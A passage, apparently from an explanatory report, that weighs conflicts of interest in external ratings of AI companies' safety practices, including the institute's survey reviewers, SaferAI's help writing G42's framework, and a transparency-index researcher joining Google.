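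The institute says its reviewers have no conflicts of interest but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. He also told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that the growing number of replies showed the companies cared.

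People who worry about catastrophic risk will give lower grades for existential safety than people who don't. This is a good reason to be cautious about the absolute grades, but it affects the ranking less because the same people judge every company. Some of the institute's harshest findings also don't depend on its opinions. For example, anyone can read the frameworks and see that the companies have weakened their promises to pause.

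SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework is a more direct conflict of interest. G42's governance score was second only to Anthropic's. SaferAI may have given good advice, but a company has an advantage when the people who wrote the criteria help it. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning, so sceptics can check G42's scores line by line.

Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, which created a conflict of interest. The team had already finalised all the scores, Klyman took no further part in the index, and a colleague independently reviewed his earlier work.
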